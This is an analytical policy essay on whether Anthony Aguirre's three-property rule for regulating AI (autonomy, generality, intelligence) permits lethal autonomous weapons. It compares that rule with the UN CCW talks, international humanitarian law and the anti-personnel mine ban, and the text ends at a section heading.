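# Lethal autonomous weapons as a test of whether narrow autonomy should be permitted

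## Why autonomous weapons are a problem for rules that permit narrow AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, mainly as a matter for the law of war. The weapons also matter for the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) because they usually have a single job, and some proposals would spare, or even legally protect, single-job systems while putting the heaviest restrictions on systems that can do almost anything a person can do.

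The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes one such proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. He traces the most serious risks of AI to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

### The terms

Autonomy is independence of action. Aguirre counts it as strong when a system can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. A self-driving car has strong autonomy. Generality is breadth of scope. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. A chatbot that drafts letters, debugs programs and explains tax forms is general. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, and the bar for high intelligence is a human expert's performance on whatever the system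 does best. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is therefore highly intelligent, although it can do nothing else.

The three-property rule is the proposal to forbid AI that is high in all three properties at once. It is paired with lenience towards narrow AI, which performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well or fast. The case for lenience rests on predictability. A chess program may play a move that no person foresaw, but it will not do anything other than play chess. Aguirre writes that narrow AI has "predictable scope and behavior but can have unpredictable results."

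A safe harbor is a legal provision that shields a developer or user from a ban, a licensing requirement or heavier liability if they meet stated conditions. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that promptly removes infringing material after a complaint does not owe damages for what its users uploaded. Aguirre's scheme uses a safe harbor to shield developers from strict liability, under which they pay for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. A developer whose system is weak, narrow or passive can return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault. Withholding the safe harbor therefore does not ban a system, because the developer may still build and sell it at greater legal risk.

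An autonomous weapon is defined by what the machine does. Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a stretch of road. The drone identifies possible targets in its sensor data, perhaps every vehicle in view. It then selects one of them and engages it, which means attacking it. A person decided to launch the drone and may have set limits on where, for how long and against what kind of object it could act, but nobody approved the particular strike.

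That last fact separates an autonomous weapon from a remotely piloted drone. The pilot may sit thousands of kilometres away, and software may keep the aircraft level and on course, but a person watches the picture, picks the target and fires. The same fact also separates the weapon from software that only recommends targets, though such software may search surveillance data and rank targets faster than any staff of analysts. So long as a person decides on each attack, the software is what Aguirre calls passive, meaning that it provides information and the user acts. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds does intervene, which keeps the software outside the definition, but may add very little to the decision.

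States disagree about the definition of autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two disputes from the 2025 talks. One was over the word "lethal" in the official name, "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word. Most states wanted to remove it, arguing that death is an effect of how people use a weapon, and that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects.

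The other disagreement was over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three functions, since a definition without identification might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among the majority who replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate requirement could make the category too narrow. Bruun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to states' interests in which of their weapons a future instrument would cover. Lawmakers who use the definition in an AI statute will face the same disagreement.

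### The argument

With the terms fixed, the problem takes five steps.

1. The three-property rule forbids AI only if it is high in autonomy, generality and intelligence together, and permits AI that lacks any one of them.
2. An autonomous weapon lacks generality.
3. So the three-property rule permits autonomous weapons.
4. Many states hold that some autonomous weapons should be banned.
5. So the three-property rule permits weapons that many states hold should be banned.

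The claim that these weapons lack generality (step 2) is true of a drone that can recognise vehicles and do little else. But an arms maker could put a general-purpose model in a drone, which might then be high in all three properties. The rule would cover that drone but permit the simpler one, which is an odd result if the broader system is more likely to notice that a soldier is surrendering.

Many states hold the view that Step 4 reports. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, relays a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a legally binding ban in November 2026 on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 halfway through that month's conference. Some of these states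 may want less than a ban. The Reuters story in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) describes the same demand as a call for binding rules to regulate the weapons, and names the United States, Russia and Israel among its opponents.

The size of the majority does not show that it is right, but its opponents' position is also hard to reconcile with a blanket permission. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that states agree that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, and that Russia and the United States resist new rules because they consider existing law sufficient. In taking that view, they accept that the law sets some limits on these weapons, whereas the three-property rule on its own would not limit a narrow weapon at all.

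### Three ways out

Autonomous weapons challenge the reason for treating narrow AI leniently, which is that its scope is predictable even when its results are not. A chess program's unpredictable result is a move on a board, but a weapon's may be which person dies, and knowing that the weapon will only ever attack is little comfort. A supporter of the rule could still accept that it permits such weapons, because it is meant to stop machines that could replace people across the board or escape their control, and a drone that hunts vehicles will do neither. On this view, letting weapons through is not a defect, because the rule was never meant to stop every danger.

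A defender could instead say that the rule was never meant to be sufficient, which is the better reading of the essay. Aguirre calls the proposed measures "far from all that will be necessary to govern advanced AI systems", and writes that a self-driving car would escape the enhanced liability but remain under the regulation it already faces. He also warns against handing life-and-death decisions to AI where that would violate moral or legal precepts, and would deal with this by applying and extending existing legal frameworks. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the essay, complaining that the November conference had produced an "empty agreement". The institute evidently does not think that being narrow is enough to make an AI weapon acceptable, though Aguirre notes that the essay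 is not its official position.

This reply works only as well as the other law it relies on. A self-driving car that falls outside the AI rule is still covered by extensive traffic and product regulation. For autonomous weapons, Le Poidevin reports, specific binding international standards "remain virtually non-existent". The general law of armed conflict still applies, and the two camps in Geneva disagree mainly about how much it covers.

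The remaining option is to add a condition, such as giving narrow AI the safe harbor unless it selects and attacks people. Aguirre suggests something similar for biology, where an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. But the three properties alone would then no longer determine which systems get the safe harbor. Once lawmakers make one exception based on use, they need a reason not to make others, and they need wording that separates the weapons they fear from the ones they are content to keep. Specialists in weapons law have worked on such wording for over a decade.

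### What humanitarian law asks of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply to attacks with any weapon. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. Under proportionality, they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected concrete military advantage. The duty of precautions requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

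Narrowness does not help with these duties and may make them harder to meet. A system that recognises one model of tank very reliably can contribute to distinction. But it cannot judge whether destroying a particular tank today is worth the danger to the families in the next building, because that depends on the state of the battle and much else outside its task. A person must make that judgement beforehand, by confining the weapon to a place and period in which the answer is unlikely to change. The limited scope that makes a narrow system reassuring in Aguirre's scheme therefore leaves more for people to do when the system is a weapon.

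States have agreed since 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They have not agreed on how much human control this requires. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross say human control and judgement are already implicit in humanitarian law, whereas the United States treats them as useful guidance for complying with it.

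### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Most of this debate takes place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties can add a protocol for a new kind of weapon, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has considered whether autonomous weapons need one. Support has grown there for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and would regulate all others.

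The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, even one with 98 supporters. The talks produced an agreed text in September 2026, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, and a conference in November had to decide what to do next. Løvold recounts that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward, according to Ziegler, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

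Because the CCW works by consensus, a single objection is enough to prevent a ban. The absence of a ban is therefore weak evidence that most states find a weapon acceptable. Any measure the CCW does adopt carries unusual weight, because even the states with the most to lose from it did not block it.

States frustrated by the veto can work through other forums. The UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, adopted its third resolution on these weapons in December 2025. The treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) were negotiated outside the UN. But such treaties bind only the states that join them, and Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025.

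### Adopt, defer or override

Lawmakers drafting an AI safe harbor can treat the weapons rules in three ways. They can copy the rules into the statute, so that a narrow system in the prohibited tier loses the harbor. They can leave weapons to weapons law, as the European Union's AI Act does by exempting military AI, which Aguirre counts among the Act's limitations. Or they can override the weapons rules within the AI law, for example by denying the harbor to every weapon that targets people, whatever the parties in Geneva decide. They could also override them with a more permissive rule, but armies would still be bound by humanitarian law.

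All three options currently have problems. Drafters who adopt would be copying an instrument that the parties have not finished, and those who defer would be relying on a forum where one government can block everything. Drafters who override would not have to wait, but if they only withhold the safe harbor, the manufacturer may still build and sell the weapon, with a lawsuit as the added risk. After a strike in a war zone, the claimant would probably be a survivor suing a foreign company over a weapon that somebody else's army launched, and such a claim may never reach court. Legislators who want nobody to make the weapon would have to prohibit it outright.

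## Aguirre's three-property rule applied to weapons

Aguirre's three-property rule is part of a graded scheme, although the objection from weapons assumes that the rule either forbids a system or leaves it alone. Governments would count and cap the computation that goes into AI models, make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for harm regardless of fault, and license systems in tiers. The three properties matter only for liability and licensing. A narrow weapon would escape the extra liability fairly easily, but not necessarily the licensing.

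### The tiers

Governments would ban outright only models that exceed a computation cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training or 10²⁰ a second when running, until an international agreement lifted the cap. A model under the cap that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a government's approval before training starts and would have to meet demanding conditions before release. So "forbid" in the three-property rule means "forbid unless the developer can guarantee safety". Keep The Future Human, the essay's campaign website, describes the ban similarly.

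The tiers below rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Tier | Systems in it | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
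| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| 4 | Above either computation cap | Ban | Ban |

Developers of two-property systems would still have to register, make a safety case and let outside testers attack the system, both with and without access to its internal workings. Developers of systems strong in only one property would face no requirements before training and might face none afterwards. How far the objection from weapons succeeds depends on which of these two tiers a weapon falls into.

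### Liability and the safe harbors

Aguirre makes a separate proposal for liability, under which the law would treat building and running a three-property system as abnormally dangerous. The developer and every other company responsible for the system would be strictly liable and would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order dangerous work to stop.

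There are safe harbors for weak systems, narrow systems, passive systems, systems that use little computation, and systems guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. A gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that hunts people would both count as narrow, since each has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks. To qualify for the harbor, the developer of a narrow system must still prepare a safety case and get it approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

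Small systems are the exception, because their developers need only supply credible estimates of the computation used. The ceiling for these systems can be at most a tenth of the caps, so it could be as high as 10²⁶ operations for training. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, took a hundred-thousandth of that. A target-recognition program of AlphaFold's size would be half a million times below the highest possible ceiling. Its developer could claim the safe harbor by supplying estimates for training and operation, without arguing that the weapon was narrow. A drone strong in all three properties could also claim it if its model were small enough, though it would still need approval under tier 3.

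The safe harbor leaves the maker of a narrow weapon in roughly the same legal position as without the law, since the maker would normally face fault-based liability anyway. The licensing tiers are the part of the scheme that could affect weapons.

### A gun and a drone in the tiers

Two example weapons are a ship's radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on, and a small drone that searches an area for people and attacks those it finds.

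The tiers apply only to weapons that contain AI. Aguirre uses that term only for systems that learn a task from data or experience, not for programs that follow a list of instructions. If engineers wrote the gun's firing rules by hand, the tiers do not apply to it, however fast it fires. The drone almost certainly qualifies, because software that picks out people in camera images usually learns to do so from examples. Suppose the gun has a learned component too.

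The drone is strong in autonomy because it flies, searches, chooses and attacks without anybody's approval. Aguirre's examples of strong autonomy are self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. The gun is a slightly harder case, since it does fewer things and a crew member may be standing by to switch it off. But trading bots count even though they do little more than buy and sell. The crew may also have only seconds to react to a missile, so their oversight is hard to call significant.

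The test for autonomy also covers any system that somebody could easily make autonomous. A drone that waits for an operator to press a button would count as strong in autonomy if changing one software setting let it act without waiting. This makes the test stricter than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on what the machine does in use.

Neither weapon is general. Aguirre does not count self-driving cars as general, even though they handle far more varied surroundings than a gun pointed at the sky.

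The remaining property is intelligence, which is judged against a human expert. No human gunner could match the gun at hitting a fast missile, so the gun is strong in two properties and belongs in tier 2. The drone also belongs in tier 2 if it finds people in a landscape as well as a trained observer does. If it does nothing at an expert's level, it is strong only in autonomy and belongs in tier 1.

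So the worse drone gets the lighter tier. This ordering is wrong for weapons, since one that is poor at telling fighters from civilians is more dangerous as a result. It makes sense for most other AI, because an incompetent system usually cannot do much damage. The safe harbor for weak systems has the same defect, though its test is slightly different, being based on the tasks a system is meant for rather than those it does best. The same drone could therefore count as strong for licensing, because it spots people well, and as weak for liability, because it cannot tell which of them are soldiers.

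### Skill at one task, or competence across many

These results depend on defining intelligence as skill at a single task. But many readers will take Aguirre's short definition, "competence at cognitive tasks", to mean competence across the whole range of such tasks, which is roughly what people mean when they call a person intelligent. By that definition, neither weapon is close to intelligent. Both are strong only in autonomy, so both fall in tier 1, where no duty is certain.

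| Weapon | Intelligence as skill at one task | Intelligence as competence across cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-guided gun | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Person-seeking drone | Tier 2 if it does something at expert level, otherwise tier 1 | Tier 1 |

The single-task reading fits the essay better. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as strong in intelligence although it does one thing, and expects expert performance across a broad range of tasks only from general models. The broad reading would also rule out narrow but intelligent systems by definition, leaving little to distinguish intelligence from generality. But a statute that copied only the short definition would leave courts to choose between the readings, and an arms maker would have a strong incentive to argue for the broad one.

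The objection from weapons is therefore overstated if it means that the drone would go through unexamined. On the better reading, a competent drone needs registration, audits and an approved safety case. The gun needs them on the same terms, because the tiers do not take into account what to most people is the main difference between the two weapons, that the gun shoots at missiles and the drone at people. A system's use affects its treatment only in tier 1, where the authorities may choose to require nothing.

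### A safety case for something built to kill

The details of Tier 2 also fit weapons badly. The developer must keep the risk of major harm below an authorised level, but a person-seeking drone is designed to cause major harm. Read literally, the requirement would keep every effective drone of this kind off the market, while the gun might pass because it destroys missiles. Regulators would presumably count only harm to the wrong people, and someone would have to define who those are. Humanitarian law protects civilians, but it also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and they may be harder for a drone to recognise.

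The approval rule has a similar gap. It would require national authorities to approve the safety case wherever the model can be used. This suits a chatbot sold in thirty countries, but for a drone it would seem to require approval from the country under attack.

### What the essay asks of autonomous systems

Other passages of the essay are stricter than the tiers. The ninth chapter of Keep The Future Human, *Engineering the future*, describes Tool AI, which Aguirre would like companies to build instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses AGI to mean AI that combines the three properties at or above the level of top human experts. His examples of the least problematic systems each have one strong property. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, a small language model is only general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the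 board game Go, is capable but narrow and "very controllable". Systems with two strong properties carry more risk and will need "major efforts to manage".

An unskilled person-seeking drone has the same profile on Aguirre's three properties as the auction bot, which shows how little we can learn about weapons from those properties. Aguirre does warn that a tool is not necessarily safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The drone is closer to the chainsaw, but it doesn't need a person to operate it.

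Aguirre also requires that Tool AI remain under human control. People should be closely involved in what the system does and should not delegate key decisions to it. To the extent that the system is autonomous, guarantees must limit its scope of action. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures of this kind, such as the mean time between failures.

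The drone breaks the rule on delegation, since choosing whom to kill is a key decision. It is less clear whether it could meet the demand for numbers. Its maker might give a believable figure for the chance that it strays outside its assigned area, because engineers can test that repeatedly. A figure for the chance that it attacks a civilian would deserve much less trust, as it would hold only in conditions like those of the tests. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that any training data can approximate the shifting and unclear conditions of war, and adds that opposing weapons will behave unpredictably by design. The gun's maker has an easier job, because speed and course help distinguish a missile from most other things in the sky.

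Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove some of these limits mathematically, for example that a person can always shut a system down. A proof about a weapon's software would not be enough, because the order to stop also has to reach the weapon. As Jones notes, a fully autonomous weapon can work without a communication link, so an enemy cannot jam it. This is a large part of its appeal to armies, but it may also leave the owner with no way to call the weapon back.

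A law containing only the tiers would omit most of this. Controllability is not a named requirement until tier 3, which neither weapon reaches.

### Life-and-death decisions and weaponry

The essay's direct remarks on the use of force are brief. One comes in a discussion of lost jobs in *Engineering the future*, where Aguirre lists life-and-death decisions beside judicial matters as cases of inappropriate automation. His call for "extending" current law suggests that he does not think it is enough, which would put him nearer to the states that want new rules on autonomous weapons than to Russia and the United States. This reading is tentative because it relies on one word and the passage does not mention weapons.

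In March 2025, Aguirre also wrote that if AI is going into weaponry and command systems, it is crucial that it be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". This amounts to a condition on military AI that no system then met. But the condition concerns whether a weapon does what its owner intends, so a perfectly reliable drone would satisfy it even if an army used it to carry out a massacre. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) notes that as weapons get better at distinguishing between people, they may comply better with humanitarian law but also become better tools for genocide and targeted killing.

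### The institute's two positions

The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, has separate positions on advanced AI and on weapons. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a pause on frontier AI experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, meaning general-purpose AI that surpasses people. The document mentions autonomous weapons only as one of several large-scale dangers that the institute tries to educate the public about.

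The Future of Life Institute is much more specific about weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page calls for a treaty to ban weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or operate beyond meaningful human control, and to regulate the others. The treaty would ban the person-seeking drone because it targets humans, however capable it is. The gun would remain legal but regulated. Jones, setting out the institute's view in 2020, counts missile defence among the acceptable military uses of AI because its target is not human. The treaty would therefore ban one weapon and allow the other, although the tiers treat them alike.

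The Future of Life Institute has pressed this case hard in 2026. In February its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "should be prohibited by the US and globally", and that such limits belong in law and not in a company's internal policy. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a September forum in New York, which it cosponsored with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty talks to begin in November. When the November conference failed to start those talks, Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue to another forum, in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

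In the acknowledgements of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre describes the essay as compatible with the institute's official position, though the opinions are his own. He also thanks Tegmark and Anna Hehir, who now heads the institute's work on military AI, for comments on the manuscript. Given those readers, he seems unlikely to have overlooked autonomous weapons. More probably, he left them to the treaty his colleagues were already seeking.

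### Whether the rule is only about losing control

That would fit the reply that the rule is about losing control of AI and was never a full account of the harm AI can do. Aguirre supports this reading when he writes that his measures are "aimed at closing the Gate to intelligence runaway". In a note, he also lists kinds of AI it would be wise to forbid as intrinsically dangerous, including systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves or escape confinement. The list is open-ended but does not mention weapons.

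The reply shows that the scheme is consistent. A person can want both strict liability for AGI and a treaty against person-seeking drones, as the institute's staff apparently do, just as a country can license cars and firearms under separate statutes. The reply also gives a reason not to expect the AGI rules to work well on weapons. The controls in tier 3 are largely meant for machines that might resist their owners, while the usual worry about a drone is how its owner will use it.

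The reply is weaker if it means that narrow weapons have nothing to do with losing control. Jones warns that these weapons act faster than people can intervene, so a clash between two forces could escalate before either government had decided anything. Aguirre's account of how people lose control includes a gradual handover under competitive pressure, and one of his examples is a commander whose adversary has AI-enhanced command and control. He asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". He is writing about AGI, which a government might be unable to stop, whereas it can stop launching drones. But the pressure to delegate is much the same. An army that removes the operator because the enemy has done so gives up some control over its own war, even if every machine works as intended.

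Jones also treats weapons as an early test, arguing that if states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they could avoid a reckless race to AGI. If Jones is right, a rule against AGI that permits autonomous weapons is less likely to succeed. But the inference from weapons to AGI is doubtful. Autonomous weapons give power to the army that owns them, so an army has a selfish reason to refuse limits. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, and that governments that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop, as the United States and the Soviet Union did once they saw that neither could win a nuclear war. If governments come to share his view, a failure to agree on autonomous weapons is poor evidence of what they will do about AGI.

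### What the reply leaves to the legislator

Even if the rule concerns only loss of control, someone still has to write the law on weapons. Legislators could build on the closer scrutiny that Aguirre's essay suggests for risky uses such as virology, and treat attacks on people as another such use. But moving the drone up to tier 3 would make approval harder to get without banning it. Tier 3 would also require alignment with human values, and nobody has specified what that means for a machine that kills people.

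The legislator would also have to decide what counts as one system. An army might connect surveillance software, a planning program and several hundred drones, each of them narrow. Writing about civilian tools, Aguirre observes that developers can combine limited components into a highly general and highly capable whole. The army's network may belong in tier 3 if regulators examine it as a whole, but it never gets above tier 2 if they examine each drone separately.

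Aguirre's criticism of the EU's military exemption suggests that he wants the law to bind armies. But he does not explain how an agency would license its own government's weapons, or what it should do if the defence ministry refused to let outside auditors see how a classified weapon works.

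## Anti-personnel mines: banned though neither general nor intelligent

An anti-personnel mine is a far simpler machine than a missile-defence gun or a drone that hunts people. A soldier buries and arms it, and it explodes when somebody steps on it, which may be that night or forty years later. It does one thing and has no intelligence by any definition. Yet most states have given it up completely, which they have not done with tanks, bombers or artillery.

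The mine ranks near the bottom on a count of Aguirre's three properties. Even its autonomy is modest, because a single explosion is neither a multi-step task nor a complex action. That would put the mine in tier 0, or in tier 1 if a regulator decided that working for years without an operator was enough autonomy. Strictly speaking, the tiers do not cover the mine, because it learns nothing and so does not count as AI.

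Anti-personnel mines test the reasoning behind lenience towards narrow systems, although nobody drafts an AI law to deal with mines. The reasoning is that people can predict what narrow systems will do. Few weapons are more predictable than a mine, since an engineer can say in advance what will happen when someone treads on it. That has not made mines acceptable, because nobody can predict who will tread on them.

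### How a mine selects its victim

Many mines have a pressure plate above a fuse. When someone steps on the plate, the fuse fires a detonator, which sets off the main charge. Others have a thin wire stretched across a path, and anyone who walks into it pulls out a pin and fires the mine. Either way, the only test for a target is whether one physical quantity has passed a threshold, perhaps a few kilograms on the plate or a tug on the wire. Anti-vehicle mines often work the same way, but they typically need greater pressure, as the Swiss mine-clearance foundation FSD notes, so a person's weight is usually too little to set one off.

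The duty of distinction depends on facts that a pressure-activated mine cannot detect. A soldier on patrol, the same soldier surrendering and a farmer all press the plate about equally hard, but only the first is a lawful target.

Whoever lays the mine can supply some of the missing judgement by choosing a path that only enemy troops use. But the mine often stays active after the front has moved and villagers have returned to walk the same path to their fields. Nobody is watching, so nobody can call off the attack. In Syria, casualties from mines and leftover explosives rose by more than 50% in 2025, to 1,602, as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

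Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84% of them were civilians. At least 1,955 died, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. The count for 2024 was 6,279, of whom 90% were civilians, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The civilian share fell, but the number of civilian casualties probably rose slightly, from about 5,650 to about 5,800. Myanmar, where the army and the militias fighting it both use mines widely, had the most casualties of any country, at 1,891.

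These totals overstate the harm from anti-personnel mines, because they include anti-vehicle mines and unexploded shells and bombs. The civilian share may also be too high, since armies have reasons to hide their losses. Civilians would be a minority only if armies were hiding more than about four in five of their losses, which is possible while Russia and Ukraine are both using mines.

### Restricting mines: amended Protocol II

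The CCW parties chose to restrict mines. Their revised rules of May 1996, in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), published by the UN Mine Action Service, leave anti-personnel mines legal but require armies to manage them:

- Armies must record where they lay mines, with coordinates from at least two reference points, and must keep the records.
- Every anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector at least the signal of 8 grammes of iron, so that people can find it later.
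- An army that lays long-lived mines by hand must mark and fence the area, have soldiers monitor it, and clear it before leaving.
- Mines outside such an area, and all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, must destroy themselves. At most 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that at most one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines that barely meet the standard, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, and up to ten may still work after four months. There is also an exception for mines that throw fragments in one direction, which an army may use without a fence for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians out.

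These rules are meant to limit the harm a mine does without changing how it selects its victim. The fence keeps civilians away from the mine, and the timer shortens the period for which the original judgement about the place has to remain correct. This is much the same approach as confining an autonomous weapon to a set area and time.

The approach depends on the army keeping control of the ground. If enemy action forces it out, it does not have to monitor or clear the mines until it returns. The new occupier must maintain the protections as far as feasible, but may have no map of the mines. Armies often lay mines where they fear losing ground, so the exception is likely to apply when the duties matter most. States could also postpone the rules on detectability and self-destruction for up to nine years.

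### Banning mines: the Ottawa Convention

Campaigners found these limits too weak, and the consensus rule made stronger ones unlikely. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (UNMAS) commits its members "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear. They may keep a few mines for training in detection and clearance. No state can join with reservations, so a mine is still illegal if it is fenced off or has a timer.

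The ban depends heavily on how the Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine, which is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The 1996 protocol's definition used "primarily designed", so a manufacturer could argue that a mine that kills people on foot is primarily meant for something else. Austria declared, in a statement recorded by the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, that the word was there only to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when somebody tampers with it. The convention dropped "primarily" and gave those mines a separate exception.

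The exception covers devices that react to tampering or other intentional disturbance, so it exempts an anti-vehicle mine that explodes when an enemy engineer tries to lift it. It does not clearly exempt one so sensitive that a passer-by sets it off by accident, though its maker could still argue that it was not designed for people.

The definition also leaves out explosives that a person sets off on command. A small charge that sprays steel balls in one direction is an illegal mine if it is set off by a tripwire, but it is legal if a soldier watches the path and fires it with a switch connected by cable, although the explosive and the wounds are the same. Amended Protocol II likewise puts remotely fired charges in a separate category of "other devices".

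| Intended target | The victim sets it off | An operator sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| People | Illegal under the Ottawa Convention | Legal, subject to humanitarian law |
| Vehicles | Legal, subject to humanitarian law | Legal, subject to humanitarian law |

The Ottawa ban therefore applies only to weapons that are meant for use against people and triggered by the victim. Generality and intelligence do not affect whether a weapon is banned, since all four kinds of explosive lack both. Autonomy matters but is not enough for a ban, because an anti-vehicle mine operates with just as little supervision and is not banned by the treaty. An AI law that treated weapons this way would have to add the target to its list of properties. The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people does something similar.

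### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The ban has had large effects. Global Rift, drawing on Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks of more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. For years, even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using them.

Five European members of the Ottawa convention have now left. Latvia and Lithuania withdrew on 27 December 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026), and Estonia left the same month. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, as Brussels Signal (2025) had said they would. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five justified their decisions by Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia never joined the convention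 and uses mines widely in Ukraine. The Finnish government said it aimed to "reintroduce anti-personnel mines", according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025).

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The United States, which has never been a member, loosened its policy in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

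Five states have left the ban and three have joined, a small net loss that leaves 162 members. The five that left all lie on or near Russia's border and have more reason than most members to expect a land invasion. A country that sees no use for mines can easily keep the ban, so these five departures are better evidence of how strong the ban is than the continued membership of 162 states. The ban held for more than a quarter of a century, and then several of the members that thought they might need mines left.

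The treaty's strictness may have contributed to withdrawals. Because the convention allows no reservations, Finland could not remain a member and keep only fenced minefields along its border, which amended Protocol II would permit. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. This clause should keep members from abandoning the ban during a war, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

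Looser limits, such as a requirement to fence minefields, might not have lasted longer, since an army at war can neglect a fence as easily as a government can leave a treaty. The ban still slows down the states that have left it. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines, which takes time and money. A ban on autonomous weapons might not cause the same delay, because an army could comply by switching off the autonomous mode in its drones and restore it later with a software update.

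### Whether a mine is a crude autonomous weapon

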